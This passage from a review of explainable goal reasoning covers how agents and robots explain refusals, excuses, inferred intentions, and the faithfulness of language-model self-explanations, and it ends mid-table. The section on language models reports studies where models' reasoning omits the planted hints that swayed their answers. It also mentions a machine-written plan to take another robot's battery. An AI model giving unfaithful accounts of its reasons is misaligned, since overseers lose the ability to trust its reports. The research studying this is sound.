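In 2018 Dannenhauer and colleagues called explainable goal reasoning "an open problem", and they knew of no planning agent that could both reject a goal and explain why. One difficulty they raise is memory, since an agent may carry out thousands of actions between conversations, and may suspend a goal, take up another and return to the first with a new plan. Storing every alternative it considered could take too much space, but working out the reasons only when someone asks could take too long.

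Working out the reasons for a decision later can produce an unfaithful explanation. If the drone reruns its planner after landing, with what it now knows about the fire, it may find a good reason for a decision that it made on other grounds. A reasonable compromise would be to store the expectations, observations and preferences that went into each decision and recompute the rest on request. That works only if the planner always gives the same output for the same input.

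It is also difficult to explain several operations in one answer that is easy to follow. Dannenhauer and colleagues propose starting with the general kind of decision and adding detail as the person asks for it. In their example, an agent first explains that it abandoned its goal because it "detected an unresolvable discrepancy". When questioned further, it explains that it couldn't carry out an action the goal required. An operator would probably prefer to hear about that action from the start.

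Later research addresses parts of this problem. Jasinski's contrasts between times cover some cases of suspending and resuming a goal. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2021) examines how an agent should choose between goal operations, which any explanation of that choice would have to draw on. But Winikoff's 2026 algorithm is still for answering questions about actions, and explaining unexpected and discarded goals is listed as work to be done in a doctoral project on home robots. Safe and Trusted AI's *Goal-based explanations for autonomous systems and robots*, which has a 2024 project number, describes the project and its plan to generate explanations while the robot is working.

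### Refusing an instruction

Dannenhauer and colleagues list several good reasons for an agent to reject a goal. The agent may know something the person doesn't. An agent helping someone carry a box, for example, may see a dangerous obstacle behind that person and should stop and warn them. Two teammates may have given the agent incompatible goals. The goal may also be unachievable, unsafe or unethical, or it may break a rule of the task, such as a ban on taking packages out of the country.

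*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) had already organised such reasons into five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. The example refusals below are invented.

| Condition | What the robot checks | A refusal in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | "I don't know how to wrap a pallet." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it, now and normally? | "My gripper is jammed." |
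| Goal priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "I have to take these brackets to station 4 first." |
| Social role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | "Only a supervisor can send me outside." |
| Normative permissibility | Would it break any rule or principle? | "Someone is standing behind the shelf you want me to push." |

Each refusal calls for a different response from the person, such as clearing the gripper, waiting, or finding a supervisor. A person told only "I can't do that" would not know which of the five applied.

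*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robot should check whether its social role obliges it to do what it is asked, and whether the action is permissible. Without the first check, a robot might follow a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Without the second, a robot might respond to a contractor's request for one more floor plank by tearing one off the neighbour's fence.

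Briggs and Scheutz implemented part of this on a Nao robot. Their main rule can be put like this:

```
The robot adopts X as a goal if
    it has an obligation to do X, and
    it does not have permission to leave X undone.
```

An obligation comes from the speaker's role, so a supervisor can give ordinary instructions, but only an administrator can give reserved ones. A safety rule permits the robot to leave X undone whenever X might harm any agent, including the robot itself. When someone gives an instruction, the program first checks whether the robot knows how to carry it out, then applies the rule above, and finally checks whether the attempt failed. The wording of the refusal depends on which check the instruction failed.

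In the demonstration, a person tells the Nao robot, which is standing at the edge of a surface, to walk forward. The robot replies that it can't because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the instruction, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person promises to catch it, and the robot accepts this and walks forward when told again.

The two refusals differ even though the edge is in the same place. On the first attempt, the robot accepted the goal, started to execute it, and stopped when its sonar detected no surface to stand on. It stored that fact, so on the second attempt the safety rule blocked the goal before the robot started to act. Both explanations are faithful, but the first is more useful because it identifies the danger. However, its use of "cannot" is slightly misleading, because the robot was able to walk forward.

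Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for blocked goals by hand, case by case, and wanted a more general method. Dannenhauer and colleagues add that the five conditions give a robot no grounds for objecting to an instruction it could carry out only at far greater expense or risk than the speaker probably realises. They also note that proving that no acceptable plan exists is generally not feasible. An honest refusal would then be "I couldn't find a safe way to do that", which invites the person to suggest one for the agent to check.

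### Excuses

A person can act on a refusal more easily if the agent explains what would have to change. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) defines an excuse as a small change to the situation that would let the agent find a plan. A household robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might explain that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. Under this definition the goal must stay the same, so giving up part of it, as in the conflict explanations for the three errands, doesn't count as an excuse.

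An excuse is an altered starting situation from which a plan exists. It may add objects, such as a spare key, but may not remove any, and it may not change a fact that contributes directly to the goal. Without this last restriction, a robot told to reach room 1 could give the excuse that it wasn't already there.

Göbelbecker and colleagues use a puzzle in which the robot starts in room 0, with locked doors to rooms 1 and 2. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Many changes would get the robot into room 1, and they rank them in three grades:

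- An **acceptable** excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys into room 0 isn't acceptable, because moving one would be enough.
- A **good** excuse is an acceptable one that no better excuse accounts for. "If door 1 were unlocked" is unsatisfactory, because the robot could unlock that door itself if it had the key. Where excuses explain each other in a circle, such as having door 2 unlocked and having the key to door 2, they count as equally good.
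- A **perfect** excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, where the designer has put a price on changing each fact.

The ranking puts root causes first, which suits someone debugging the robot, but a person with a job to finish may need a different explanation. Suppose the warehouse robot can't fetch brackets from a locked cage because its access badge has expired. "If my badge were valid" is the better excuse by these rules, since a valid badge would let the robot open the cage. But if renewing the badge takes a day and the worker has a key with her, "if the cage were unlocked" is more useful to her.

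Excuses can also expose errors in what the robot believes. Göbelbecker and colleagues developed the idea while working on a household robot whose vision system sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. When such a robot explains that it could bring a cup if there were one on the table, an owner who can see a cup there learns that the robot's vision is at fault.

Finding an excuse is theoretically about as hard as planning if the excuse can introduce only a limited number of new objects. Without a limit, no program can always determine whether an excuse exists. Göbelbecker and colleagues report that their algorithm found excuses in practical settings in reasonable time.

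The method covers only goals for which the agent has no plan. The Nao at the edge had a plan but rejected it as unsafe, and the person had to guess that offering to catch the robot would help. If the search also covered the robot's safety rules, the robot could say, "I would walk forward if someone were there to catch me."

### Changing behaviour to regain trust

A robot may also keep its goal but change how it pursues that goal. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha developed a robot that estimates how much its operator trusts it and tries other behaviours when the estimate is low. They call the estimate inverse trust, because trust measures usually estimate how far an agent should trust others. Floyd and Aha (2017) added explanations of why the robot changed its behaviour. The explanations draw on the stored cases that the robot already uses to decide how to adapt, so it needs no additional knowledge.

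The warehouse robot might say, "I am driving more slowly because you seemed unhappy with how fast I was going." The robot could easily be wrong about the reason, because an estimate of how much someone trusts it doesn't by itself show what they dislike. The worker may have been stopping it because the floor was wet, and once the robot has given its reason, she can correct it.

Floyd and Aha tested the system in simulated scenarios and found that its explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of the robot's behaviour. This tests the explanations' accuracy, but does not show whether hearing them restores trust or whether that trust would be appropriate. A robot that adapts to please its operator could become more trusted without becoming more reliable. Guan (2024) examined the reverse case in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an agent explained how much it trusted the human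 and how its behaviour had changed as a result. The study measured people's trust in the agent and their satisfaction with its explanations.

### Refusals tested on people

Very little of the work on new and changed goals has involved human listeners. The drone is a thought experiment, and Cox and his colleagues measured their block-stacking agent's performance without testing how well people understood it. Refusal has had more attention. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz had only demonstrations of their own system, but they had already studied how people respond when a Nao robot, controlled by a hidden human, protests.

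In that study, published in 2014, participants told the Nao to knock down towers of coloured cans. They had seen it finish building the red one. It knocked down the others without complaint, but protested when told to destroy the red tower, and showed signs of distress if they insisted. It gave in after three repeated requests. According to Briggs and colleagues' summary, nearly everyone who hadn't left the red tower until last responded to the refusal by choosing a different tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. The effect was similar in later versions when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot wasn't humanoid, and when it protested in text.

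People evidently take a robot's refusal seriously, at least when little is at stake. The effect of the explanation is harder to judge, because the robot also acted upset.

Briggs and colleagues also report an online experiment on wording. Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos in which a humanoid Pepper robot taught two people to play the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other either asked Pepper for a hint on how to win or asked it to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper responded with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong.

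Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh a response to the request for a hint, and liked the robot significantly less after it. They thought the mild question wasn't harsh enough for the request involving the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker and they didn't like the robot significantly less afterward. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should probably err on the mild side.

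In both responses, Pepper directed a moral objection at the person who had asked. A worker who asks the robot to fetch brackets when its battery is flat has done nothing wrong, so these results offer little guidance on how the robot should tell her it can't bring them.

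## When the agent's goals are learned rather than written down

Every method described so far explains an agent's decisions using goals, plans or rules that someone wrote into it. Many agents have none of these written in. They learn how to act from rewards, or a large language model decides what they do next. Someone then has to infer what the agent was trying to achieve, and a wrong answer can sound as good as a right one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

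### Why a BDI agent can be faithful

Jason, the BDI programming language mentioned earlier, implements an abstract language called AgentSpeak. A recharging plan for the warehouse robot might look like this:

```
+!restore(battery) :
    low(charge) & not spare(bench)
    <-
    go_to(charger); dock.
```

The first line names the goal, the second lists the guards (conditions that the agent's beliefs must satisfy), and the last gives the actions. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), the agent considers a plan only while it holds the goal, and adopts it only if the guards hold. If the robot says, "I am going to the charger to restore my battery, because my charge is low and I know of no spare," it is citing the goal and beliefs that the program checked before the robot moved. This plan would not have run if any of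 them had been missing.

Translating an explanation into English can still make it inaccurate. In Jason, `not spare(bench)` means only that the robot has no stored belief that there is a spare at the bench, so translating it as "There is no spare at the bench" would overstate what the robot believes.

People may also ask about a purpose that nobody encoded, such as keeping the aisle clear. If the software answered with a sensible guess, its explanation would be plausible but not faithful to how the agent made its decision.

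Learned components also cause problems outside perception. Agiollo and Omicini also cover systems that use machine learning for an agent's desires, intentions and actions. If a neural network ranks the robot's goals, the log can accurately record that recharging came first but not why, because the network's weights contain no reason that anyone could quote.

### Recording what a learning agent expects

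In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. In one common method, it learns a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but that number doesn't show what the action is meant to achieve.

Suppose a robot has time either to deliver brackets to station 4 or to clear the pallets. Each job earns 10 points, and both are up the north aisle. Ignoring any discount for delay, the Q-value of driving north is 10 whichever job the robot expects to do. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) uses a similar example to prove that when a task has several equally good solutions, nobody can reliably recover the expected outcome from the Q-values afterwards. An engineer could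 still run the trained robot in a simulator to see where it goes, but that would show how it behaves now rather than what it learned to expect.

Their solution is to record the expected outcomes during training, in a table they call a belief map. For each action in each situation, the map (H) stores how often the agent expects to make every possible later move. The agent updates it alongside the Q-values:

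```
Q(s, a) moves towards  reward for (s, a)   + γ × Q(s', best next action)
H(s, a) moves towards  one count of (s, a) + γ × H(s', best next action)
```

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *s'* the situation that follows, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 for the future. In the warehouse, the map for "drive north" might hold a 1 for unloading at station 4 and a 0 for collecting pallets. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives a Q-value of 1 × 10 + 0 × 10 = 10. If the robot expected to collect the pallets instead, the entries would be 0 and 1, and the Q-value would still be 10.

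Yau and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the Q-value if both tables start at zero. The two are then equal at the start, and each update keeps them equal because both tables change by the same rule and at the same rate. The belief map can therefore be used to break the Q-value down into its parts.

They tried the method on three standard problems. In blackjack, the map of a well-trained agent holding 10 showed that it expected to keep drawing cards until it had a high total. Another agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated the chance of going bust. In a taxi simulation, they subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one to give a contrastive explanation based on what the agent expected to happen after each. In one case the two maps showed different routes that were equally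 good, an example of the ambiguity in their proof.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, which replaces the tables with neural networks. The networks start from random values, so the first step of the proof fails. Yau and colleagues still obtained informative maps from deep networks, but they warn that such a map could misrepresent what an agent intends. The maps are also pictures of expected states, which suit a developer better than a worker in a hurry.

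An agent can expect an outcome without intending it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A rewarded agent arguably wants what earns the reward, but its learned habits may not count as beliefs. Duff also offers a test of failure, under which an outcome is intended only if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. The robot expects to use charge on its way to station 4, but a delivery that used none would not be a failure. So it doesn't intend to drain its battery, even though its belief map would include this.

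### Inferring goals from behaviour

Sometimes nobody can change how the agent was trained, or even look inside it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, infer its goals from what it does:

1. Record the agent's actions and the situations in which it takes them.
2. Describe each situation in simple terms that the person understands, such as "carrying brackets" or "at the charger".
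3. Count how often each action and next situation follow from each situation. The result is a policy graph.
4. Propose a desire, defined as taking a certain action in certain situations, such as unloading when at station 4 with brackets.
5. For every situation, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This is its intention value.
6. Attribute the intention only where the value reaches a chosen threshold.

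Suppose the robot turns into the north aisle on 90 percent of its trips from the stores, and 80 percent of the trips that go north end with it unloading at station 4. If there is no other route to the station, the intention value for the delivery as the robot leaves the stores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer to "What do you intend to do?" would include the delivery. To answer "Why did you turn north?", the method checks whether the turn raised the intention value. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

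Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. In one situation, an agent had an intention value of 0.82 for delivering soup, and the method could list the steps the agent would probably take, which were to pick up the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. In another kitchen, the same kind of agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires, so the method could not explain its behaviour. Giving no explanation is better than inventing one, and the observer then knows to propose other desires.

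However, a high intention value is only a forecast. The robot drains its battery on every delivery, so an observer who proposed that as a desire would find strong support for it. Even sensible proposals can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that on every recorded trip, the robot leaves the stores with brackets and a low battery, docks at the charger beside station 4, and then unloads. Delivering and recharging would both have an intention value of 1. At least three sets of goals fit the record, and only trips under different conditions would separate them:

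| What the robot is after | With a full battery | With no brackets to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, with charging only as a means | Goes straight to station 4 | Stays in the stores |
| A full battery, with delivery only because the station is nearby | Stays in the stores | Goes to the charger |
| Both | Goes straight to station 4 | Goes to the charger |

To know whether the robot will come when its battery is full, a worker needs the row for that situation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't properly answer questions about what the agent would have done in other circumstances, because such questions require a causal model as well as statistics. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) looks for evidence of intention using more information, namely a mathematical model of the environment and the agent's full policy, which specifies an action for every state. With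 both, an analyst could look up what the robot would do with a full battery without waiting for it to happen.

Intention values also combine the agent's choices with the effects of its surroundings. Suppose one robot turns north on only 45 percent of trips, but the aisle is usually clear and 80 percent of those trips succeed. Another turns north on 90 percent of trips, but obstructions mean that only 40 percent of them succeed. Both have an intention value of 0.36. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) proposes comparing this value with a *potential intention*, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. If the robots always turned north, the first would reach 0.8 and the second 0.4. The first is well below its potential because it usually goes another way, while the second is close to its potential and is limited mainly by obstructions.

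Montese's main aim is to explain agents that pursue several intentions at once. In one example, a self-driving car is changing lanes and brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The existing method, which Montese and colleagues have applied to data from real driving, can explain that the car stopped to avoid a collision. Montese wants the explanation to add that the car had meant to change lanes safely, and put safety first when the two intentions conflicted. This requires inferring the car's priorities from its choices and working out whether each intention helps, hinders or has no effect on another. The work is part of an unfinished doctoral project.

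Montese writes the car's sample explanation in the first person, as "I prioritised safety". This could mislead a passenger, because the explanation would come from an outside model of the car's behaviour, not from the car's own record of its decision. A more honest explanation would be "The car usually brakes when another vehicle cuts in, which suggests that it puts safety first."

### Do language models give their real reasons?

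An agent driven by a language model readily gives a reason when asked. One way to check the reason is to change the condition it cites and run the decision again. If the warehouse robot says it is going to the charger because its battery is low, an engineer can replay the decision with a full battery. If the robot still goes to the charger, the low battery wasn't decisive. One replay is not enough, because a language model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

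Researchers often run this test in reverse, by planting a hint and checking whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used several kinds of consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models.

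*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a much larger test of 12 reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a stolen answer key. Young analysed 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, using another language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 percent of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent. A different automated judging method put the overall figure at 83 percent, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

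A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the answers may also just have been brief because the prompt asked the models only to select an answer. Either way, a worker who reads only the robot's final message would often miss what influenced it.

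Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to what a collaborator needs, which is whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next time. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, such as an older patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

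```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains from 11 to 37 percent. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, the opposite of what someone relying on that principle would have predicted.

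Langley and colleagues suggested this kind of measure for explainable agents, but the predictors here were not people. The gains were much smaller for moral dilemmas (6 percent) than for diabetes diagnosis (43 percent), which is a bad sign for explanations of how an agent weighs one goal against another.

Planted hints and patient records are rather artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the causes of odd behaviour in real conversations. An AI investigator edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and compared how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, a model misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses because the names of the inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once.

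They then tested whether a strong language model could predict the effects of such edits. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions, so using such tools is not yet a dependable substitute for rerunning the model. Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked fairly well. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific predictions they contained were often wrong.

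The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points over explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict both themselves and each other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The studies used different tasks and models, so both results could be right. In either case, the advantage is too small to justify accepting a model's explanation of its actions without checking it.

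Most of this evidence concerns single answers, not agents pursuing a goal over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text, tracking what the agents reported believing and which action they favoured as they reasoned. The agents generally became less uncertain as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the favoured action. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the opening of an agent's reasoning with the opening from another decision, the agent's action followed the inserted text. The written reasoning therefore affects what these agents do, but an explanation such as "I turned left because I came to believe the right side was blocked" may not describe how it does so.

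### Combining a language model with a BDI agent

One response is to store the goals in a BDI program and use a language model only where it helps. How much of the explanation remains faithful then depends on what the language model is used for.

In the most cautious design, the language model handles only the conversation. ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe in *Let Me Talk to You!*, lets new or existing Jason agents understand and produce ordinary language. The agent's goals, beliefs and plans can stay the same, just as the conversational tools for goal conflicts still relied on planning software to compute the answers. As with those tools, the language model can misread a question or embellish a reply. If it turns "I know of no spare" into "I checked the whole warehouse for a spare", the worker is misinformed even though the log is correct. Showing the original log entry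 beside the reply would let someone catch the error.

A language model can also write plans. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025) extends AgentSpeak so that agents can obtain new plans this way, which helps in situations the programmer didn't foresee. Suppose the model writes a plan for a robot to restore its battery by taking another robot's. The log can show that the robot adopted this plan to restore its battery and that the guards held, but not why the plan takes another robot's battery or whether it will work.

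In NatBDI, a system described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers write the plans in a restricted form of English, and a learned model decides whether the agent's beliefs imply the conditions for using one. For instance, it might infer from "the bench is empty" that there is no spare battery. If no plan fits, the agent falls back on reinforcement learning, and there is then no plan to cite when explaining its decision.

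| What the learned model does | What the log can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Translates messages | The goal, beliefs and plan behind the action | That the worker received an accurate account of them |
| Writes plans | Which goal the plan served and which conditions held | Why the plan contains those steps |
| Matches beliefs to written plans | Which plan ran and which beliefs the agent held | Why the model thought those beliefs were enough |
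| Chooses the goals | Which goal the agent adopted, and when | Why it adopted that goal |

The entries in the middle column assume that every action goes through the BDI program. If the language model can also operate the robot directly, the log may list the robot's official goals accurately while the robot does something unrelated to them. Agiollo and Omicini warn of a related trend, in which developers see how well learned models perform and stop representing beliefs, goals and intentions. They are mainly concerned with sound software engineering, but the trend also matters to the worker at station 4. Without a stored goal to check, she can rely only on the robot's own account of what it is trying to do.

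## Experiments on which explanations people prefer

A BDI agent's log usually contains several true answers to "why did you do that?", and a designer has to decide which the agent should give. To study this choice, researchers have often shown people several explanations of the same action and asked which they prefer, or how useful each one is.

### Goals or beliefs?

Harbers and colleagues advised citing both the goal and the belief directly above an action. They based this advice on three studies, which they summarised in 2010. In one, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a simulated fire aboard a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought would best help a trainee. Of their 88 explanations, 62 had one element and 26 had two. Harbers and colleagues could classify every element as a goal (62) or a belief (52). The instructors then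 chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

In another study, 20 people new to firefighting read about a house fire and chose among four explanations for each of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. The table shows the percentage of the time each group chose each kind of explanation. An "if" action is one the agent performs only under certain conditions.

| Action type | Group | Goal above | Goal two levels up | Belief above | Belief two levels up | Next step |
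|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Instructors | 33 | 50 | 13 | 4 | Not offered |
| All | Novices | 25 | 16 | 50 | Not offered | 9 |
| Seq | Instructors | 51 | 21 | 28 | 0 | Not offered |
| Seq | Novices | 43 | 14 | 34 | Not offered | 10 |
| One | Novices | 8 | 8 | 85 | Not offered | 0 |
| If | Novices | 2 | 2 | 97 | Not offered | 0 |

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, describe the remaining study, in which 30 people who knew how to make pancakes judged explanations from a virtual cook. Each person rated only one kind of explanation, so ten people rated goals, ten rated beliefs and ten rated next steps. Their average ratings for usefulness, from 1 to 5, were:

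| Action type | Goal above | Belief above | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Seq | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| One | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Explanations that cited goals scored slightly higher on average than those that cited beliefs, but none scored very high. Harbers and colleagues call the best scores above average because they take 2.5 as the middle of the scale. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so its middle is 3, and even the best explanations scored only around the middle.

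The cooks' own choices suggest why: when shown the goal tree, they marked an average of 1.7 elements that they would cite for each action, often a goal and a belief together. Broekens and colleagues concluded that explaining an action always seems to require at least one element besides its parent goal. For an action that the agent chose from several options, they suggested giving the belief that enabled it, the parent goal, and the condition on that goal.

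### Do experts prefer goals and novices beliefs?

The instructors and cooks tended to prefer explanations that gave goals, while the novices tended to prefer ones that gave beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task may explain the difference. If goals are easier to infer than beliefs, as Malle argues, a newcomer will learn more from being told a belief. Experts may not realise that trainees can work out the goal for themselves, or they may pay more attention to the task as a whole.

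Much of the difference between novices and instructors disappears when only the types of action both groups judged are compared. Over all their choices, the novices picked a belief about 63 percent of the time and the instructors 25 percent. But seven of the novices' 16 actions were "one" or "if" actions, for which nearly everybody picked a belief, and the instructors had none of these. On the "all" and "seq" actions, the novices picked a belief 43 percent of the time. The two groups hardly differed on "seq" actions alone (34 percent for novices, 28 percent for instructors). Most of the remaining gap comes from the "all" actions (50 percent for novices, 17 percent for instructors), and the instructors judged only three of those.

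The two groups were also answering different questions, since the instructors chose explanations to help a trainee and the novices chose explanations that helped themselves. An instructor who found belief-based explanations more informative might still have picked a goal-based one because the trainee needed to learn the procedure.

The cooks' ratings offer some support for the suggestion. The cooks rated goals above beliefs for "one" actions, the type for which novices overwhelmingly chose beliefs. But they judged a different task with a different goal tree, and none of them compared a goal with a belief directly.

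Kaptein later studied whether these preferences differ with age. In an experiment first published in 2017, 19 children aged 8 to 11 with type 1 diabetes and 19 parents listened to a Nao robot describe nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy. For each action, the robot offered one goal and one belief, and the listener had to choose the one that better helped them understand the action. For example, when the robot told Jimmy to take dextrose for low blood sugar, the goal was to teach him to cope with such episodes, and the belief was that he didn't yet know how to.

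The median child chose the goal for 67 percent of the actions and the median parent for 78 percent. Both groups preferred goals significantly more often than chance, and the parents' preference was significantly stronger (p = 0.042), though the gap was small, at one action in nine. Kaptein had predicted this gap, reasoning that adults particularly want to know the purpose of what someone is teaching them. Kaptein also suggests that the children may have been keener to see things from the robot's point of view, and so more interested in its beliefs.

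All of these families were familiar with diabetes, so their general preference for goals fits the idea that experts prefer them. But the experiment had no comparison group of people who knew nothing about diabetes, so it can't show that familiarity caused the preference. Two surveys of household robots, described below, offer a rough check, because nearly everyone is familiar with housework. If familiarity made people prefer goals, the people surveyed should have preferred them too, but they didn't.

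The subject of a person's expertise also matters. The navy instructors knew the procedure the virtual firefighters followed. The worker at station 4 may know the warehouse thoroughly but not know how the robot decides when to charge, which would make her an expert on some of its actions and a novice on others.

### Giving a goal and a belief together

Kaptein's listeners had to choose between a goal and a belief, but an agent can give both. In 2024, Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, compared explanations that gave both with explanations that gave only one. They showed 28 actions by a household robot to 468 people in the UK, with one explanation for each action. Each person saw seven explanations that cited a belief, seven that cited a goal, seven that cited both, and seven that only restated the action. For example, the belief given for preparing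 a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the robot, from 1 to 7.

Adding up the seven ratings for each kind of explanation gives a score between 7 and 49. The median was 42 for the combination, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. The combination scored significantly higher than every other kind, and 64 percent of people gave it their highest or joint-highest score. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant.

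This is the best evidence that an agent should normally give both a goal and a belief, as Harbers and colleagues had recommended. It does not show why people liked the combination, because a goal and a belief together contain more information than either alone, and Kopecka and colleagues did not compare the combination with an explanation that gave two beliefs.

They also tested whether people's attitudes and thinking styles predicted which explanations they liked. The table shows the average change in each score for a one-point increase in each characteristic. "n.s." means the association was not statistically significant.

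| Characteristic | Belief | Goal | Both | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the robot rational | +0.84 | +0.81 | +0.60 | +0.24 (n.s.) |
| Considers the robot autonomous | +0.50 | +0.22 (n.s.) | +0.46 | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Has a positive attitude to the robot | +0.92 | +1.43 | +0.78 | +1.56 |
| Feels anxious about the robot | −0.34 (n.s.) | −0.20 (n.s.) | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.02 (n.s.) |
| Looks for causes in both actor and situation | +0.28 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) | +0.64 | −0.84 (n.s.) |

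Kopecka and colleagues had expected several of these groups to favour beliefs in particular, for instance because people who considered the robot rational might want to hear about its reasoning. Instead, those people gave higher ratings to every explanation that contained a reason, and people with a positive attitude rated all explanations higher, including restatements. People who enjoy effortful thinking showed no distinct preference. The changes are also small on a scale from 7 to 49, so they give designers little basis for tailoring explanations to each user's personality.

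To correct for the general tendency to rate everything highly, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's restatement score from their other three scores. On these adjusted scores, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals, and anxious people seemed to find reasons less useful. Both results are less informative than they look. Subtracting the same number from a person's belief and goal scores can't change which is higher, so the significant difference must come from running the test on three kinds of explanation instead of four. About three quarters of anxiety's effect on the adjusted belief scores comes from anxious people rating restatements higher, rather than rating beliefs lower.

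Survey participants read that a robot had prepared a meal, but they didn't see the robot or what else was going on in the kitchen. Mentioning a belief about mealtimes might have added less to the explanation for someone in the kitchen who could see the clock.

### Do people want to hear what the agent preferred?

People have tended to like explanations that cite a valuing. Winikoff and colleagues describe two surveys. In the first, published in 2018, 109 online participants read about the choice between kitchen, office and shop coffee. The researchers divided them into three groups and told each group a different outcome. Everyone then ranked five explanations. If the coffee came from Ann's office, these were roughly:

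- **Valuing and belief:** it was the best coffee available, and I had no money.
- **Vague valuing:** it was the best coffee available.
- **Specific valuing:** it was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's.
- **Beliefs:** I had no money, and Ann was in.
- **Goal and enabling belief:** I wanted coffee, and Ann was in.

People preferred the specific valuing and the combination of valuing and belief to the other three explanations. In two of the groups, they also preferred the combination to the specific valuing alone. The vague valuing ranked last except in the group whose coffee came from the shop, where "the best coffee available" was a good reason. The goal with its enabling belief, which is close to what Harbers and colleagues recommend by default, ranked below explanations that compared the options.

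Winikoff and Sidorenko published the other survey in 2023. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. They again ranked five explanations, this time built from valuings, beliefs, desires and links. The valuing was that the bus was the quickest way home and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. The link was that SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.

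| What the explanation contained | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|
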